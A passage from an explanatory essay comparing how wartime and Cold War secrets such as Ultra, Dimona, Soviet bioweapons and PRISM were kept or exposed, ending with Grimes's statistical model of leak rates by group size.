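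These rules had drawbacks. Winterbotham claimed that Air Chief Marshal Dowding was removed as head of Fighter Command because he could not tell his critics about the decrypts behind his decisions. That story rests largely on Winterbotham's memory, which was poor on other matters, but some historians do think that excessive caution reduced Ultra's value. Allied commanders sometimes broke the rules when a target was tempting enough. The most dangerous breaches were at sea, where they attacked some meetings between submarines and their supply ships without a convincing cover story.

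### Why Germany went on using Enigma

An Enigma machine enciphered each letter by passing an electric current through rotors, which moved with every keystroke, and a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters. To read the message, the receiver needed an identical machine with the same settings. Polish mathematicians first broke the German military version in December 1932, with the help of a spy in the German cipher administration. In July 1939 they gave their methods to Britain and France.

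Within weeks of the conquest of Poland, German investigators learned that the Poles had broken Enigma. Meyer describes their capture of a group of Polish cipher staff carrying secret papers, including decrypts of German messages. The prisoners admitted that Enigma had been broken, but the interrogators could not find out how. Other captured papers showed surprisingly large salaries for two mathematics students from Poznań. The army's cipher officer kept the documents and never showed them to his counterpart at the armed forces' high command, because the two were on bad terms.

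The Germans studied the machine again and found a weakness. At the start of each message, the operator chose a rotor setting, enciphered it twice and sent the result. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. With enough messages from a single day, an analyst could use this pattern to work out that day's settings. The investigators doubted that the Poles had done this, because it seemed to require either a special machine or a very long time on punched-card equipment. The Germans changed the procedure in 1940 anyway.

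They also had the plugboard swap ten pairs of letters instead of six, which raised the number of possible arrangements from about 100 billion to about 150 trillion. Security improved by much less than that, because the British codebreakers did not have to try the plugboard arrangements one at a time. They guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, and their machines, called bombes, eliminated rotor positions inconsistent with the guess. Tordella reports that by 1944 Britain had almost 200 bombes and the United States more than 100.

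Several more warnings came from prisoners. One in North Africa said that the British and Americans were working together using a large "park" of punched-card machines. Meyer suspects that the prisoner had mentioned Bletchley Park and that the interrogator mistook the name for a description of the equipment. Nobody followed up the report. Two senior officers from the Polish cipher bureau, whom the Germans had held since 1940 without realising who they were, volunteered in 1943 or 1944 that Poland had read Enigma for years before the war. They had been too senior to know the mathematics. The German expert who questioned them didn't press for details, and his colleagues concluded that the problem was in the past.

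The most serious warning arrived in August 1943. Chris Intel Corner (2014), a blog that draws on American archives, quotes a German naval file about a message dated 10 August that came through Switzerland. A Swiss-American in the US Navy Department had reported that the Allies were decoding the operational orders to U-boats. The Abwehr, German military intelligence, considered him its best agent in Washington. The German navy had reason to believe him, because Allied forces had turned up at all its U-boat meeting places between 3 and 11 August. It considered whether the Allies had broken Enigma and left the question open, but preferred to blame radar and treason. The US Navy's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 German Naval Communication Intelligence* records that the German naval communications service set up a new radar section that month.

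Both explanations were reasonable up to a point. Allied radar was good and did help sink U-boats. Treason was also plausible, because French files captured in 1940 showed that someone in the German high command had sold cipher information to France in the early 1930s. That made it easier to suppose that another official was selling the daily Enigma keys. The Germans responded by adding more keys, so that a traitor could betray only a small part of the traffic, and extra settings known only to officers. These changes made Bletchley's work harder, but they left the machine in use and were aimed at a spy when the main problem was mathematical.

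Secrecy within the German government also made it harder to discover that Enigma had been broken. Hitler had ordered in 1940 that nobody should learn a secret he did not need for his own work. According to Meyer, the navy apparently did not know the full story of the Polish decrypts, and the high command did not know about the agent in Washington. An investigator with both pieces of evidence would have had a much stronger case that the cipher was compromised.

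Accounts differ on how far the Germans were deceived. Ratcliff stresses their unshakeable faith in their machines, and *Times Higher Education* reports that some of the wartime codemakers accepted only in 1974 that their ciphers had been broken. Meyer thinks the senior men who claimed such confidence after the war were hiding earlier doubts. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50 per cent secure and stopped sending operational orders by radio. In 1944 a young naval lieutenant named Frowein showed that an attacker could recover the key by correctly guessing 50 letters of a message, which was close to Bletchley's method. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but too late to matter.

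Meyer argues persuasively that suspicion was widespread, especially among junior staff. But German commanders kept sending secrets by Enigma until the end of the war. A new rotor that would have made the machine much harder to break was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma safe. They also kept trusting Tunny completely. The suspicion did not amount to exposure, but it came close, and Meyer says Allied success hung "by a very slender thread".

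### Keeping the secret after the war

Even after victory, the codebreakers wanted to keep Ultra secret permanently. GCHQ, as the Bletchley organisation became, expected to use the same methods against future enemies. It also feared that if Germans learned how completely the Allies had read their messages, they would say they had not been fairly beaten, and a new myth of betrayal would emerge, like the one that had helped the far right after 1918. On 31 July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinated the British intelligence services, told the Chiefs of Staff that the existence of this intelligence "should NEVER be disclosed".

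The committee was not confident this would work. Officials could burn British records or lock them up, but captured German records were turning up all over Europe. A historian who compared these with the British ones would notice that Allied commanders had often reacted to German decisions faster than any spy could have reported them. According to Aldrich, officials worried at least as much about historians working out the secret this way as about veterans talking.

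They responded with a programme of official history, which Aldrich calls the last deception operation of the Second World War. They proposed to tell the official historians about Ultra, have them sign a promise to conceal it, and set up a body to check what the historians wrote. By November 1947 naval intelligence officers were screening the official naval histories. In February 1948 the committee drew up a directive for chief historians on how to protect the secret.

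It is less clear how many historians knew about Ultra. Campbell says that most of those who wrote the main official series on strategy and campaigns did not. That is consistent with Aldrich's evidence if officials told only the senior historians and those most likely to discover the secret. Two who knew, the naval historians Stephen Roskill and Arthur Marder, reportedly complained angrily about the restrictions, but they obeyed them. Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian who had probably heard about Ultra, came closest to warning the public. In a 1951 book he wrote that governments like to give historians the keys to all the drawers but one, while spreading the belief that the last drawer holds nothing important.

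Officials also read the memoirs of generals, ministers and diplomats before publication. Winston Churchill left Ultra out of his war history without being told to. But he wanted to print the exact text of wartime telegrams, and GCHQ worried that the Soviets might compare them with intercepted British messages and break the cipher. Stewart Menzies, the head of SIS, raised this with him over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was unimpressed by the argument but agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

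This secrecy depended on American cooperation. In March 1946 British officials, horrified by an early draft, got the Americans to remove references to deception from General Eisenhower's final report on the invasion of France. The memoirs of Eisenhower's aide, Harry Butcher, appeared that year only after edits that made deception look like a minor battlefield trick. Hiding the deception also protected Ultra, because the Allies had used decrypts to check whether the Germans believed the false information. New Zealand and other Commonwealth countries adopted the same policy.

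American cooperation had limits. Congress's inquiry into Pearl Harbor revealed in 1946 that the United States had read Japan's diplomatic ciphers before the attack. The disclosure dismayed British officials, because the obvious next question was whether anyone had read Germany's. Hardly any historian pursued that question for more than twenty years.

Retired insiders with powerful friends caused more trouble than historians did. In 1950 Duff Cooper, a former minister, published a novel about a real operation in which British intelligence had used a corpse to plant false papers on the Germans. Nobody prosecuted him. Ewen Montagu, the naval officer who had run the operation, was furious and pressed the government either to prosecute Cooper or to let Montagu publish his own account. The government let him publish *The Man Who Never Was* in 1953, but officials made him leave out Ultra and present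 the operation as a one-off escapade. As late as 1968, officials made Donald McLachlan remove every reference to Ultra from his book on naval intelligence, and the published text had asterisks where the deletions were.

### How it came out

The first book on the breaking of Enigma was Władysław Kozaczuk's *Bitwa o tajemnice* ("Battle for Secrets"), published in Warsaw in 1967. It described the work of the Polish codebreakers, but it was in Polish and few people in the West noticed it. The same year, the American writer David Kahn published a long history of codebreaking. Kahn said that the Soviets had broken Enigma messages by 1942, but he did not credit the Western Allies with doing so. He mentioned "Ultra" once, apparently thinking it was another name for the American work on Japanese ciphers.

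Gustave Bertrand's *Enigma* followed in France in 1973. Bertrand had run French intelligence's work with the Poles, and the Germans had arrested and questioned him during the war without learning anything about that work. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, judged that Bertrand had left little for anyone else to reveal about how the Allies broke the machine. Bertrand had much less on how they used the results after 1940. Deutsch blamed the book's muted reception on British and American readers' indifference to books in other languages. He also pointed out that earlier French and German writers had mixed true claims about codebreaking with sensational, doubtful stories, so historians had dismissed all of it.

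Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* came out in English in 1974 and caused a sensation. He had run the system that delivered Ultra to commanders, and Sir John Slessor, a former Chief of the Air Staff, vouched for him in a foreword. He also described what Ultra had done, battle by battle, which made the book matter to anyone interested in the war. The book was full of mistakes. Tordella, who had long been the NSA's deputy director, found it absurd that Winterbotham credited the American victory at Midway to Japanese use of Enigma machines. From a codebreaker's point of view, he thought it helpful that the book was so bad, but he still objected to its publication because it revealed to other countries how capable Allied codebreakers had been thirty years earlier.

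Some intelligence officials wanted the British government to try to stop Winterbotham. Aldrich gives several reasons why it did not. The memoirs of Kim Philby, a senior SIS officer who had spied for Moscow, had made British intelligence look foolish in 1968, and some officials wanted the public to hear about a success. Another insider, the Oxford historian John Masterman, had already broken the ban on disclosing deception operations in 1972 with a book about captured German agents whom Britain had turned, which he published in the United States to avoid British secrecy law. The security services wanted to prosecute him, but the foreign secretary, who had been at Masterman's old college, refused. Masterman did not mention Ultra, though a careful reader could have worked out that the British had an excellent way of checking what the Germans believed.

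Officials also knew that the journalist Anthony Cave Brown was close to publishing a long book covering Ultra. And the secret was losing its practical value. After the war, a number of poorer countries had used Enigma and similar machines for diplomatic messages, which Britain and the United States were reading. Kahn theorized in 2002 that these machines were wearing out by the 1970s, so there was less to lose by admitting that they had never been secure.

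By then the government was preparing to reveal some of the story itself. The cabinet secretary, Burke Trend, had been pressing for an official history of wartime intelligence since 1969, and ministers approved the work in 1971 without deciding whether to publish it. Winterbotham was an insider breaking the silence, but his book was only partly a leak, because the government no longer cared enough to stop him. The Public Record Office began to release the decrypts in 1977, and the first volume of the official history, by the Bletchley veteran Harry Hinsley and his colleagues, appeared in 1979.

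### John Cairncross

Moscow knew about Ultra before any of these books appeared. John Cairncross, who had passed on Lord Hankey's atomic papers, moved to Bletchley Park in 1942 and worked in Hut 3 until the summer of 1943. Sigint Historian's *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (2025), a blog post on newly released files from MI5, the British security service, says that his Soviet controller had encouraged him to join either the codebreakers or SIS. According to a historical note from the US Department of Defense (2015), the army was about to call Cairncross up, and he used his knowledge of foreign languages to arrange a transfer to Bletchley.

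Hut 3 was a good place for a spy because its staff handled finished translations, so Cairncross did not need to understand the mathematics or have access to the machines. He took decrypts due for destruction, including Tunny messages between German commanders, and hid them in his trousers to leave the building. He moved them to his bag at the railway station and delivered them to his controller in London. Separation between huts gave little protection against someone whose own hut received so much of the decrypted intelligence.

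Britain was already giving Stalin some intelligence from Ultra through official channels, but it disguised the source so that the Soviets would not learn about the codebreaking. The leaked decrypts made the source obvious because they contained German messages word for word. Soviet officers at first suspected a trap because the material was so good and so plentiful, but then found that it was accurate.

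It is harder to establish how much the decrypts helped the Soviets on the battlefield. The usual claim concerns Kursk, the tank battle of July 1943. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* quotes *The Mitrokhin Archive*, a history based on notes from KGB files, which says that Cairncross's air force decrypts enabled Soviet pilots to destroy more than 500 German aircraft on the ground in early strikes. The US Department of Defense note also says he most likely enabled the Soviets to prepare for the offensive. However, Britain had officially warned Stalin about the attack, so the decrypts may mainly have persuaded him to believe the warning. Cairncross's own account was also shaky, since according to Sigint Historian he first told MI5 that the battle was Kharkov. A KGB total of 5,832 documents is often quoted as a measure of his importance, but it covers everything he supplied from 1941 to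 1945, in several jobs.

Cairncross also risked exposing the secret to Germany. *Times Higher Education* reports an estimate that German codebreakers may eventually have read as much as 70 per cent of Soviet air force messages. If a Soviet headquarters had mentioned the source of its information by radio, the Germans might have got the confirmation that their own inquiries never produced. There is no sign that this happened, but that was partly luck, because the British did not know Moscow had the secret and so could not control how it was handled.

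Cairncross was probably not Moscow's only source on Ultra. Philby's section of SIS handled decrypts of German intelligence messages, and Aldrich notes that Philby had also visited the London office that broke diplomatic ciphers. Philby's memoirs, which the KGB meant to embarrass SIS, mentioned neither that office nor Ultra. The leak to Moscow did not become public for about twenty years.

MI5 questioned Cairncross in 1951, after finding notes in his handwriting in the flat of another Soviet spy, Guy Burgess, but could not gather enough evidence to charge him. He left the civil service the next year. On 16 February 1964 he confessed to an MI5 officer in Ohio, and The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* says he described his recruitment in 1936 and his work on decrypts at Bletchley. *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (Markson, 2025) reports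 that he admitted spying until 1951. Nobody ever prosecuted him. The public learned that he had been a spy in 1979, and the files on his confession opened only in January 2025.

His confession should have changed how officials thought about the secret. GCHQ had wanted to hide Ultra from future enemies, and from 1964 MI5 had good reason to think that the most important of them, the Soviet Union, had known about it since the war. Yet in 1968 officials were still cutting the word "Ultra" out of McLachlan's book. Britain kept Ultra secret from Germany until the war was won and from its own public for almost thirty years after that, but not from Soviet intelligence.

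## What separates large secrets that were kept from those that were lost?

Cairncross gave Moscow the Ultra decrypts during the war, yet people often cite Ultra as a secret that was kept, in contrast to the Manhattan Project, which leaked. In *Ultra, Enigma, Secrets and Squealing*, the pseudonymous blogger Beach Combing (2011) discusses the writer Robin Ramsay's claim that Ultra shows how hundreds or even thousands of people can keep quiet for decades. The blogger mistakenly believes that the Soviet Union never learned of the codebreaking, and finds this remarkable.

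The records of Bletchley and Los Alamos look much more alike when each adversary is considered separately. Historians know of no German spy inside either programme, and Soviet intelligence infiltrated both. The public learned of each only when a government announced it or stopped trying to block a book about it. Any unusual discretion among Bletchley's staff cannot explain much, because both programmes lost their secrets to the Soviet Union.

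Whether a secret was kept depended largely on who wanted it and whether anyone inside wanted them to have it. MI5 had caught nearly all of Germany's spies in Britain, and Germany had few admirers among the staff at Los Alamos or Bletchley. The Soviet Union had sympathisers in both Britain and the United States who could put a volunteer in touch with an intelligence officer. From 1941 it was also fighting Germany, so a communist in either programme could tell himself that he was helping an ally.

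The number of people who understood the secret seems to have mattered less. General Groves told almost none of his workers, while Bletchley's managers told thousands. If the number had been decisive, Germany would probably have learned about Ultra fairly quickly. Moscow's best sources, Fuchs and Cairncross, both had jobs that gave them a broad view of the work.

The atomic bomb and Ultra could both be leaked on paper, but a thief had to take far more documents to give away the bomb. Germany could have changed its machines once it believed that the Allies were reading Enigma. Ultra was therefore the more fragile secret, and it survived partly because German officials explained the warnings away.

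Ultra also had to stay secret for longer during the war, about five years compared with three for the Manhattan Project. Keeping it secret for the three decades after the war was probably easier, because Germany could no longer act on it.

### Seven more programmes

Both cases come from one war and involve the same spy services, so these factors are worth checking against later secrets. Biopreparat was a supposedly civilian network through which the Soviet Union developed biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Dimona is the site in the Negev desert where Israel built a reactor and made plutonium for bombs. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) ran American spy satellites, including Corona, the first to return photographs from orbit. The F-117 was the first combat aircraft designed around stealth,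 which made it hard to detect by radar. GCHQ's secret was a mathematical discovery, public-key cryptography. PRISM was an NSA programme that collected emails and other data from American internet companies.

| Programme | Staff | People in the know | Years kept from the public | Who learned first | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at its peak | Perhaps several thousand | 3 (1942–45) | Moscow, by 1942 | Spies |
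| Ultra | About 9,000 at Bletchley Park | Thousands | 34 (1940–74) | Moscow, by 1943 | Spy |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 65,000 | Unknown; about 30 of 4,200 at one institute | 19 (1973–92) | Britain, 1989 | Defector |
| Dimona | 2,700 in the 1980s | Unknown; 150 worked in the most secret plant | 3 for the reactor (1957–60), 29 for the details of the arsenal (1957–86) | United States, 1960 | A businessman's remark |
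| South Africa's bomb | 230 to 300 at its peak | Probably at least half | 19 (1974–93) | Moscow, 1976 or 1977 | Probably satellites |
| NRO and its satellites | No reliable figure | Unknown | 31 officially (1961–92), 12 in practice | The press, 1971 | Unknown |
| F-117 | 2,500 at its base | Unknown | 10 (1978–88) | The press, 1986 | A crash, then unnamed officials |
| Public-key cryptography | A few mathematicians | A small circle at GCHQ and the NSA | 27 (1970–97) | Academics, 1976 | Independent discovery |
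| PRISM | Tens of thousands at the NSA | Unknown | 6 (2007–13) | The press, 2013 | Contractor |

Several of these figures are uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, puts the South African workforce in 1989 at 300. *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (Buys, 2007) puts it at about 230, and estimates that 400 people worked directly on the programme over its whole life. The starting dates are also debatable. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, shows that South African officials disagree about whether they were building a weapon from 1974 or only from 1977.

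The column for how many people knew the secret has the weakest data, because governments sometimes publish how many people they employed but rarely how many of those people understood what they were working on.

### What the staff thought of the work

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he defected to Britain while abroad for a scientific conference. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he told interviewers that for a long time he had not known that his work broke the treaty. He had repeatedly tried to turn some of the research to civilian uses, and had grown increasingly distressed when he could not.

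Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, also objected to what he had helped to make. He photographed the inside of the plant before he left in 1985 and took the pictures to the *Sunday Times*, which published his account on 5 October 1986. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) described an underground factory that had been producing atomic warheads for twenty years. Israeli agents had kidnapped Vanunu before the account was published, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed PRISM in June 2013, said that the public should be able to judge what the NSA was doing. The NSA's defenders replied that the programme was lawful and that he had no right to decide to expose it.

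None of these men acted as soon as he learned the secret. Vanunu worked at Dimona for about nine years, and Pasechnik directed his institute for longer. A background check when they were hired would have missed the problem, because their views changed on the job.

South Africa chose its staff more successfully. It hired only people born in the country who held no other citizenship, and most had already worked for the state or its companies. Buys surveyed 118 of them years later and found that about two-thirds had felt a sense of loss when the programme ended. They were proud of it and found it hard to return to ordinary work. Only 6 per cent had regarded it as just a job. The respondents chose whether to reply, so the survey may overstate the staff's loyalty.

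A dispute over redundancy pay tested that loyalty. In March 1994, a year after the government had revealed the programme, 16 former employees threatened to sell what they knew to the highest bidder unless they received better redundancy payments, worth more than a million dollars in all. They backed down after Armscor, the state arms company, threatened to prosecute them and obtained a court order. Some of them told Buys they had been bluffing.

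No whistleblower from this programme is known, even though apartheid South Africa was one of the most condemned governments in the world and plenty of people would have been glad to expose its bomb. But the government could fill a few hundred posts from the part of the population most likely to support it. Groves was short of talent and had to be much less selective.

### Compartments, and the people who cross them

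*Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) gives two reasons why security agencies hide things from their own staff. A foreign infiltrator then finds less to steal, and a leaker who copies documents in bulk has fewer to copy.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had one cover story for outsiders and another for its own staff. Each Biopreparat institute devoted about 15 per cent of its work to real civilian research, which it could describe to neighbours. Staff with a low clearance were told that the secret work was defence against biological attack. Only those with a special clearance officially knew that they were developing weapons, and at Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had it. More people surely knew in practice. Igor Domaradsky, one of the programme's senior scientists, remarked that even a novice would have understood what the work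 was for.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that even the programme's managers had no access to the highest decisions, such as how the armed forces would use the weapons. Almost everything outsiders know about the programme comes from Biopreparat's former scientists and administrators. The military officers who ran the other half have only denied it or called it defensive, and the relevant documents remain secret. Compartmentalisation therefore kept a good part of the programme secret even after two senior defections and the collapse of the state.

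It did not protect what Pasechnik knew, and as a director he had needed to know a lot. Western governments had suspected a Soviet bioweapons program since 1979, when anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants, besides the military ones, and says that their full extent emerged only through defectors.

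Vanunu and Snowden had much humbler jobs. Vanunu operated equipment in the plant that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, where only 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees worked. Snowden had been a systems administrator, and administrators can often open files they have no need to read. Koval's job as a radiation officer had similarly let him move around Oak Ridge. A security service that watches mainly scientists and officials tends to overlook people in jobs like these.

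The US Air Force limited what new F-117 recruits could give away by delaying when it told them about the stealth aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993), the pilot Al Whitley recalls a meeting at a Nevada air base in 1980. A colonel asked him to postpone staff college and fly the A-7, an ageing attack aircraft, and told him to decide before he left the room. Whitley agreed. For several months he and the other recruits trained on the A-7 and believed that this was their mission. Senior officers told each man about the stealth aircraft individually, when they judged that he was ready. A pilot who talked before then could have revealed only that he was training on an old aircraft.

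### Partners and neighbours

Israel could not build the Dimona reactor alone. France agreed in 1957 to supply it, and Norway agreed in 1959 to sell the heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium. Israel was hiding the project mainly from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and might have pressed both suppliers to withdraw.

*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the first known report of the reactor to the summer of 1960, when an American businessman told diplomats in Tel Aviv about the site, which he had heard about from an Israeli oil executive. In September the American ambassador flew near the site by helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, the Israeli Treasury official with him, said it was a textile plant. Cohen recalled 55 years later that he had made this up on the spot, though a relative of his wife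 really had designed textile plants in the area. By that September, Western military attachés could already photograph the reactor dome from outside the site.

By December American intelligence had concluded that one major purpose of the site was to make plutonium for weapons, and the story had reached the press. David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, irritably asked the ambassador why people in the United States told everybody everything. Cohen and Burr argue that the project might not have survived if Washington had discovered it a year or two earlier. This seems plausible, since in 1958 Israel had little more than an agreement and a building site. By the end of 1960 the reactor was largely built and the Eisenhower administration had only weeks left in office.

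Israel's bomb had been an open secret for years when Vanunu revealed the size of the arsenal, which experts who questioned him put at between 100 and 200 weapons. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from ten years earlier in which 62 per cent of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb, and only 4 per cent believed it had no nuclear weapons.

South Africa had fewer partners to worry about. It bought machine tools and furnaces abroad through clandestine networks, but it made many sensitive parts itself. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, notes that the weapons were technically simple and that the country was one of the world's largest uranium producers, so it did not need to import any. The F-117 programme's neighbours were the staff of an air base. Every Monday, passenger jets flew about 2,500 people from there to the remote airfield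 at Tonopah, and brought them home on Friday. Many of the staff knew what the flights were for but seldom mentioned it, and thousands of relatives learned not to ask.

### Exposure that began without an insider

South Africa's staff were loyal, but they could not hide a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. In 1977 they were preparing to test a device, without its uranium core, in a shaft there. Soviet intelligence noticed the work and alerted the United States in early August. American analysts soon confirmed it, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from Western governments. Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, says only that satellites had supposedly seen the site.

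A spy may also have been involved. Dieter Gerhardt, who commanded a South African naval base and worked for Moscow, told an interviewer from the Institute for Science and International Security that Soviet officials had shown the Americans evidence of the nuclear programme in 1976. He said they raised a military strike on the enrichment plant as one option. Gerhardt heard this from a Russian and did not say where the evidence came from, so his account is only weak support for the idea that it came from a spy.

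South Africa's nuclear weapons programme continued for twelve years after its test site was discovered. Its managers became very careful about outward signs. They moved uranium at night, marked the turning to the weapons plant with a sign that said "Workshop", and refused to put advanced communications equipment on the roof. To inspect one of the old shafts in 1987, they built a shed over it and held target practice nearby as cover. Foreign governments suspected that South Africa had nuclear weapons but did not know how many. The government did not entirely mind this suspicion. It planned to neither confirm nor deny that it had the weapons, and to tell Western powers privately if an invasion threatened.

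The F-117 lost much of its secrecy through accidents. One crashed near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986, and the Air Force sealed off the area and refused to say what had crashed. Reporters then began to find insiders willing to talk. *The Washington Post* quoted unnamed defence sources who said that about fifty stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the true number, and *The Sacramento Bee* described the base. A second F-117 crashed in October 1987, followed by an A-7, the training aircraft that had served as the cover story. Journalists noticed that the A-7's pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed near Bakersfield, which helped to expose the cover story.

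In November 1988 the Pentagon admitted that the F-117 existed, because it could no longer justify the expense of hiding something so many people were discussing. It still kept nearly everything else about the plane secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* dates the first public showing to April 1990.

GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography was about as easy to hide as a secret can be, because the work needed no factory or test site. James Ellis showed in 1970 that the idea was possible, and two younger colleagues had found practical methods by 1974. A few pages would have been enough to give it away, but nothing of substance got out before American academics published the same ideas. One of them, Whitfield Diffie, later heard a rumour about the British work and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis told him very little. GCHQ confirmed the story only in December 1997, a few weeks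 after Ellis died and about two decades after the ideas became public.

### Discoverers who kept quiet

The satellites were an unusual secret because the US government had begun by talking about them. Richelson (2008), in *Out of the Black*, notes that one satellite project appeared in the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory in April 1961. The NRO was founded in secret that September. The Kennedy administration feared that if it boasted about the satellites, Soviet leaders would feel obliged to shoot at them, as they had shot down an American U-2 spy plane the year before. It had little hope of hiding the satellites from Moscow, but it wanted to avoid a public quarrel. Moscow, which soon had spy satellites of its own, went along with this.

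*The New York Times* mentioned the NRO briefly in 1971, and nobody followed it up. In 1973 a congressional report disclosed it by mistake. For some years the Pentagon would confirm that the office existed if a reporter asked, but then it stopped. As late as 1991 a former director of the CIA had to invent another name for the NRO in an article. The government acknowledged the office in September 1992. By then Soviet intelligence had already learned more than the public. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former junior CIA employee, sold it the manual for the KH-11, then the newest American spy satellite, for $3,000.

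Britain and the United States were similarly discreet about Soviet biological weapons. After months of questioning Pasechnik, they raised the matter privately with Moscow in May 1990 and asked for no publicity. They did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was negotiating with them on many other issues. A British and American team inspected some of the sites in January 1991, also in secret. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme publicly in 1992, and the British press did not name Pasechnik until the following January, in The Spectator (1993).

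The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, began to suspect in 1991 that South Africa had made nuclear bombs, because it found a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Its rules required it to keep this confidential. Leaks about the inspections reached the newspapers, and the African National Congress, the main opponent of apartheid, pressed the government for answers. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had made the bombs.

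American officials were quiet about Dimona for political reasons, but they also became less sure of what they knew. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found only one American intelligence report, from December 1960, that plainly stated the site would include a plant for extracting plutonium. Later reports treated the question as open until the end of the decade, when the American and Israeli governments reached a secret understanding about Israel's nuclear status.

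Someone who discovers a rival's secret usually has good reasons not to publicize it. Publicity may reveal the source, start a crisis or prompt the rival to hide things better. So a foreign government may know a secret long before the public does, as with Ultra. Moscow knew about South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test about sixteen years before de Klerk's speech.

### Which factors recur

The most damaging exposures came from insiders who had wide access and for whom something mattered more than keeping the secret. The physicist Fuchs, the civil servant Cairncross, the institute director Pasechnik, the technician Vanunu and the contractor Snowden had little else in common, and only Fuchs and Cairncross wanted to help the Soviet Union. They also needed someone to tell. Vanunu and Snowden went to newspapers, which would not have helped Fuchs in wartime, and Pasechnik had to wait for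 a trip abroad.

The number of people involved is a much poorer guide to whether a secret will last. Some 65,000 people worked in the Soviet biological programme, and it ran for about 16 years before a senior insider defected. South Africa's nuclear programme had a few hundred people, and a rival noticed it within about three years of the decision to build a test site. The Soviet government had advantages that a democracy lacks, including closed borders and no free press, but they only delayed the exposure. Harsh penalties did not stop insiders either. Fuchs and Vanunu both spent years in prison, and Pasechnik risked worse if the KGB caught him leaving.

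Bletchley Park is the main exception among the large programmes, at least with respect to Germany. Thousands of its staff understood the secret, and none gave it to the enemy, because none had both the wish and the means. Its example would reassure a holder whose only adversary was one its staff detested. South Africa is a different kind of exception, because careful hiring seems to have prevented insider leaks, but physical preparations exposed the programme. GCHQ's staff also kept their secret, but the agency still lost its lead.

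The nine cases give fairly good but not overwhelming support to the claim that people are the most likely route of exposure. People caused the first serious exposure of the Manhattan Project, Ultra, Biopreparat, Dimona and PRISM. Physical evidence probably came first for South Africa and certainly did for the F-117. It is unclear how the press learned of the NRO, and GCHQ's discovery was never really exposed before others matched it. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so five out of nine should not be read as a probability. Not all five involved a betrayal, since the businessman who told American diplomats about Dimona thought he was describing a power station.

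## Can the chance of a leak be calculated from the number of people?

Headcount was a poor guide to how long the nine programmes stayed secret. It may do better when combined with a leak rate, the chance per person per year that someone holding a secret gives it away. The best-known attempt to do this is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes, a physicist testing conspiracy theories, estimated how long NASA could have hidden a faked moon landing, or drug companies a cure for cancer, if everyone involved had a tiny chance of talking each year. The same arithmetic would work for a hidden AI programme if its leak rate could be estimated.

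### How the model works

Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has the same chance, *p*, of giving it away in any one year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps the secret all year is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one gives it away is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Grimes treated this last figure as the average number of leaks per year. He then used a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently of one another, such as cars arriving at a traffic light. If such events happen on average *φ* times a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is exp(−*tφ*), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. So the chance *L* that a constant group has lost its secret by time *t* is:

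L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

The model covers only exposure from inside the group, and it assumes that a single leak is enough.

To find *p*, Grimes used three secrets that had already come out, which were PRISM, the Tuskegee study and a scandal at the FBI's forensic laboratory. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis for decades without giving them penicillin. In the FBI case, the scientist Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the laboratory's methods were unsound. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting *L* to 0.5 and solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − (1 − (ln 2)/*t*)^(1/*N*), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

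| Case | People | Years hidden | Fitted *p*, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the PRISM rate, about one person in 245,000 per year, because it was the most favourable to the conspirators. Even at that rate, a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure in under four years. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. He calculated that a group could keep the risk of exposure below 5 per cent for five years with at most 2,531 members, for ten years with at most 1,257, and for a century with at most 125.

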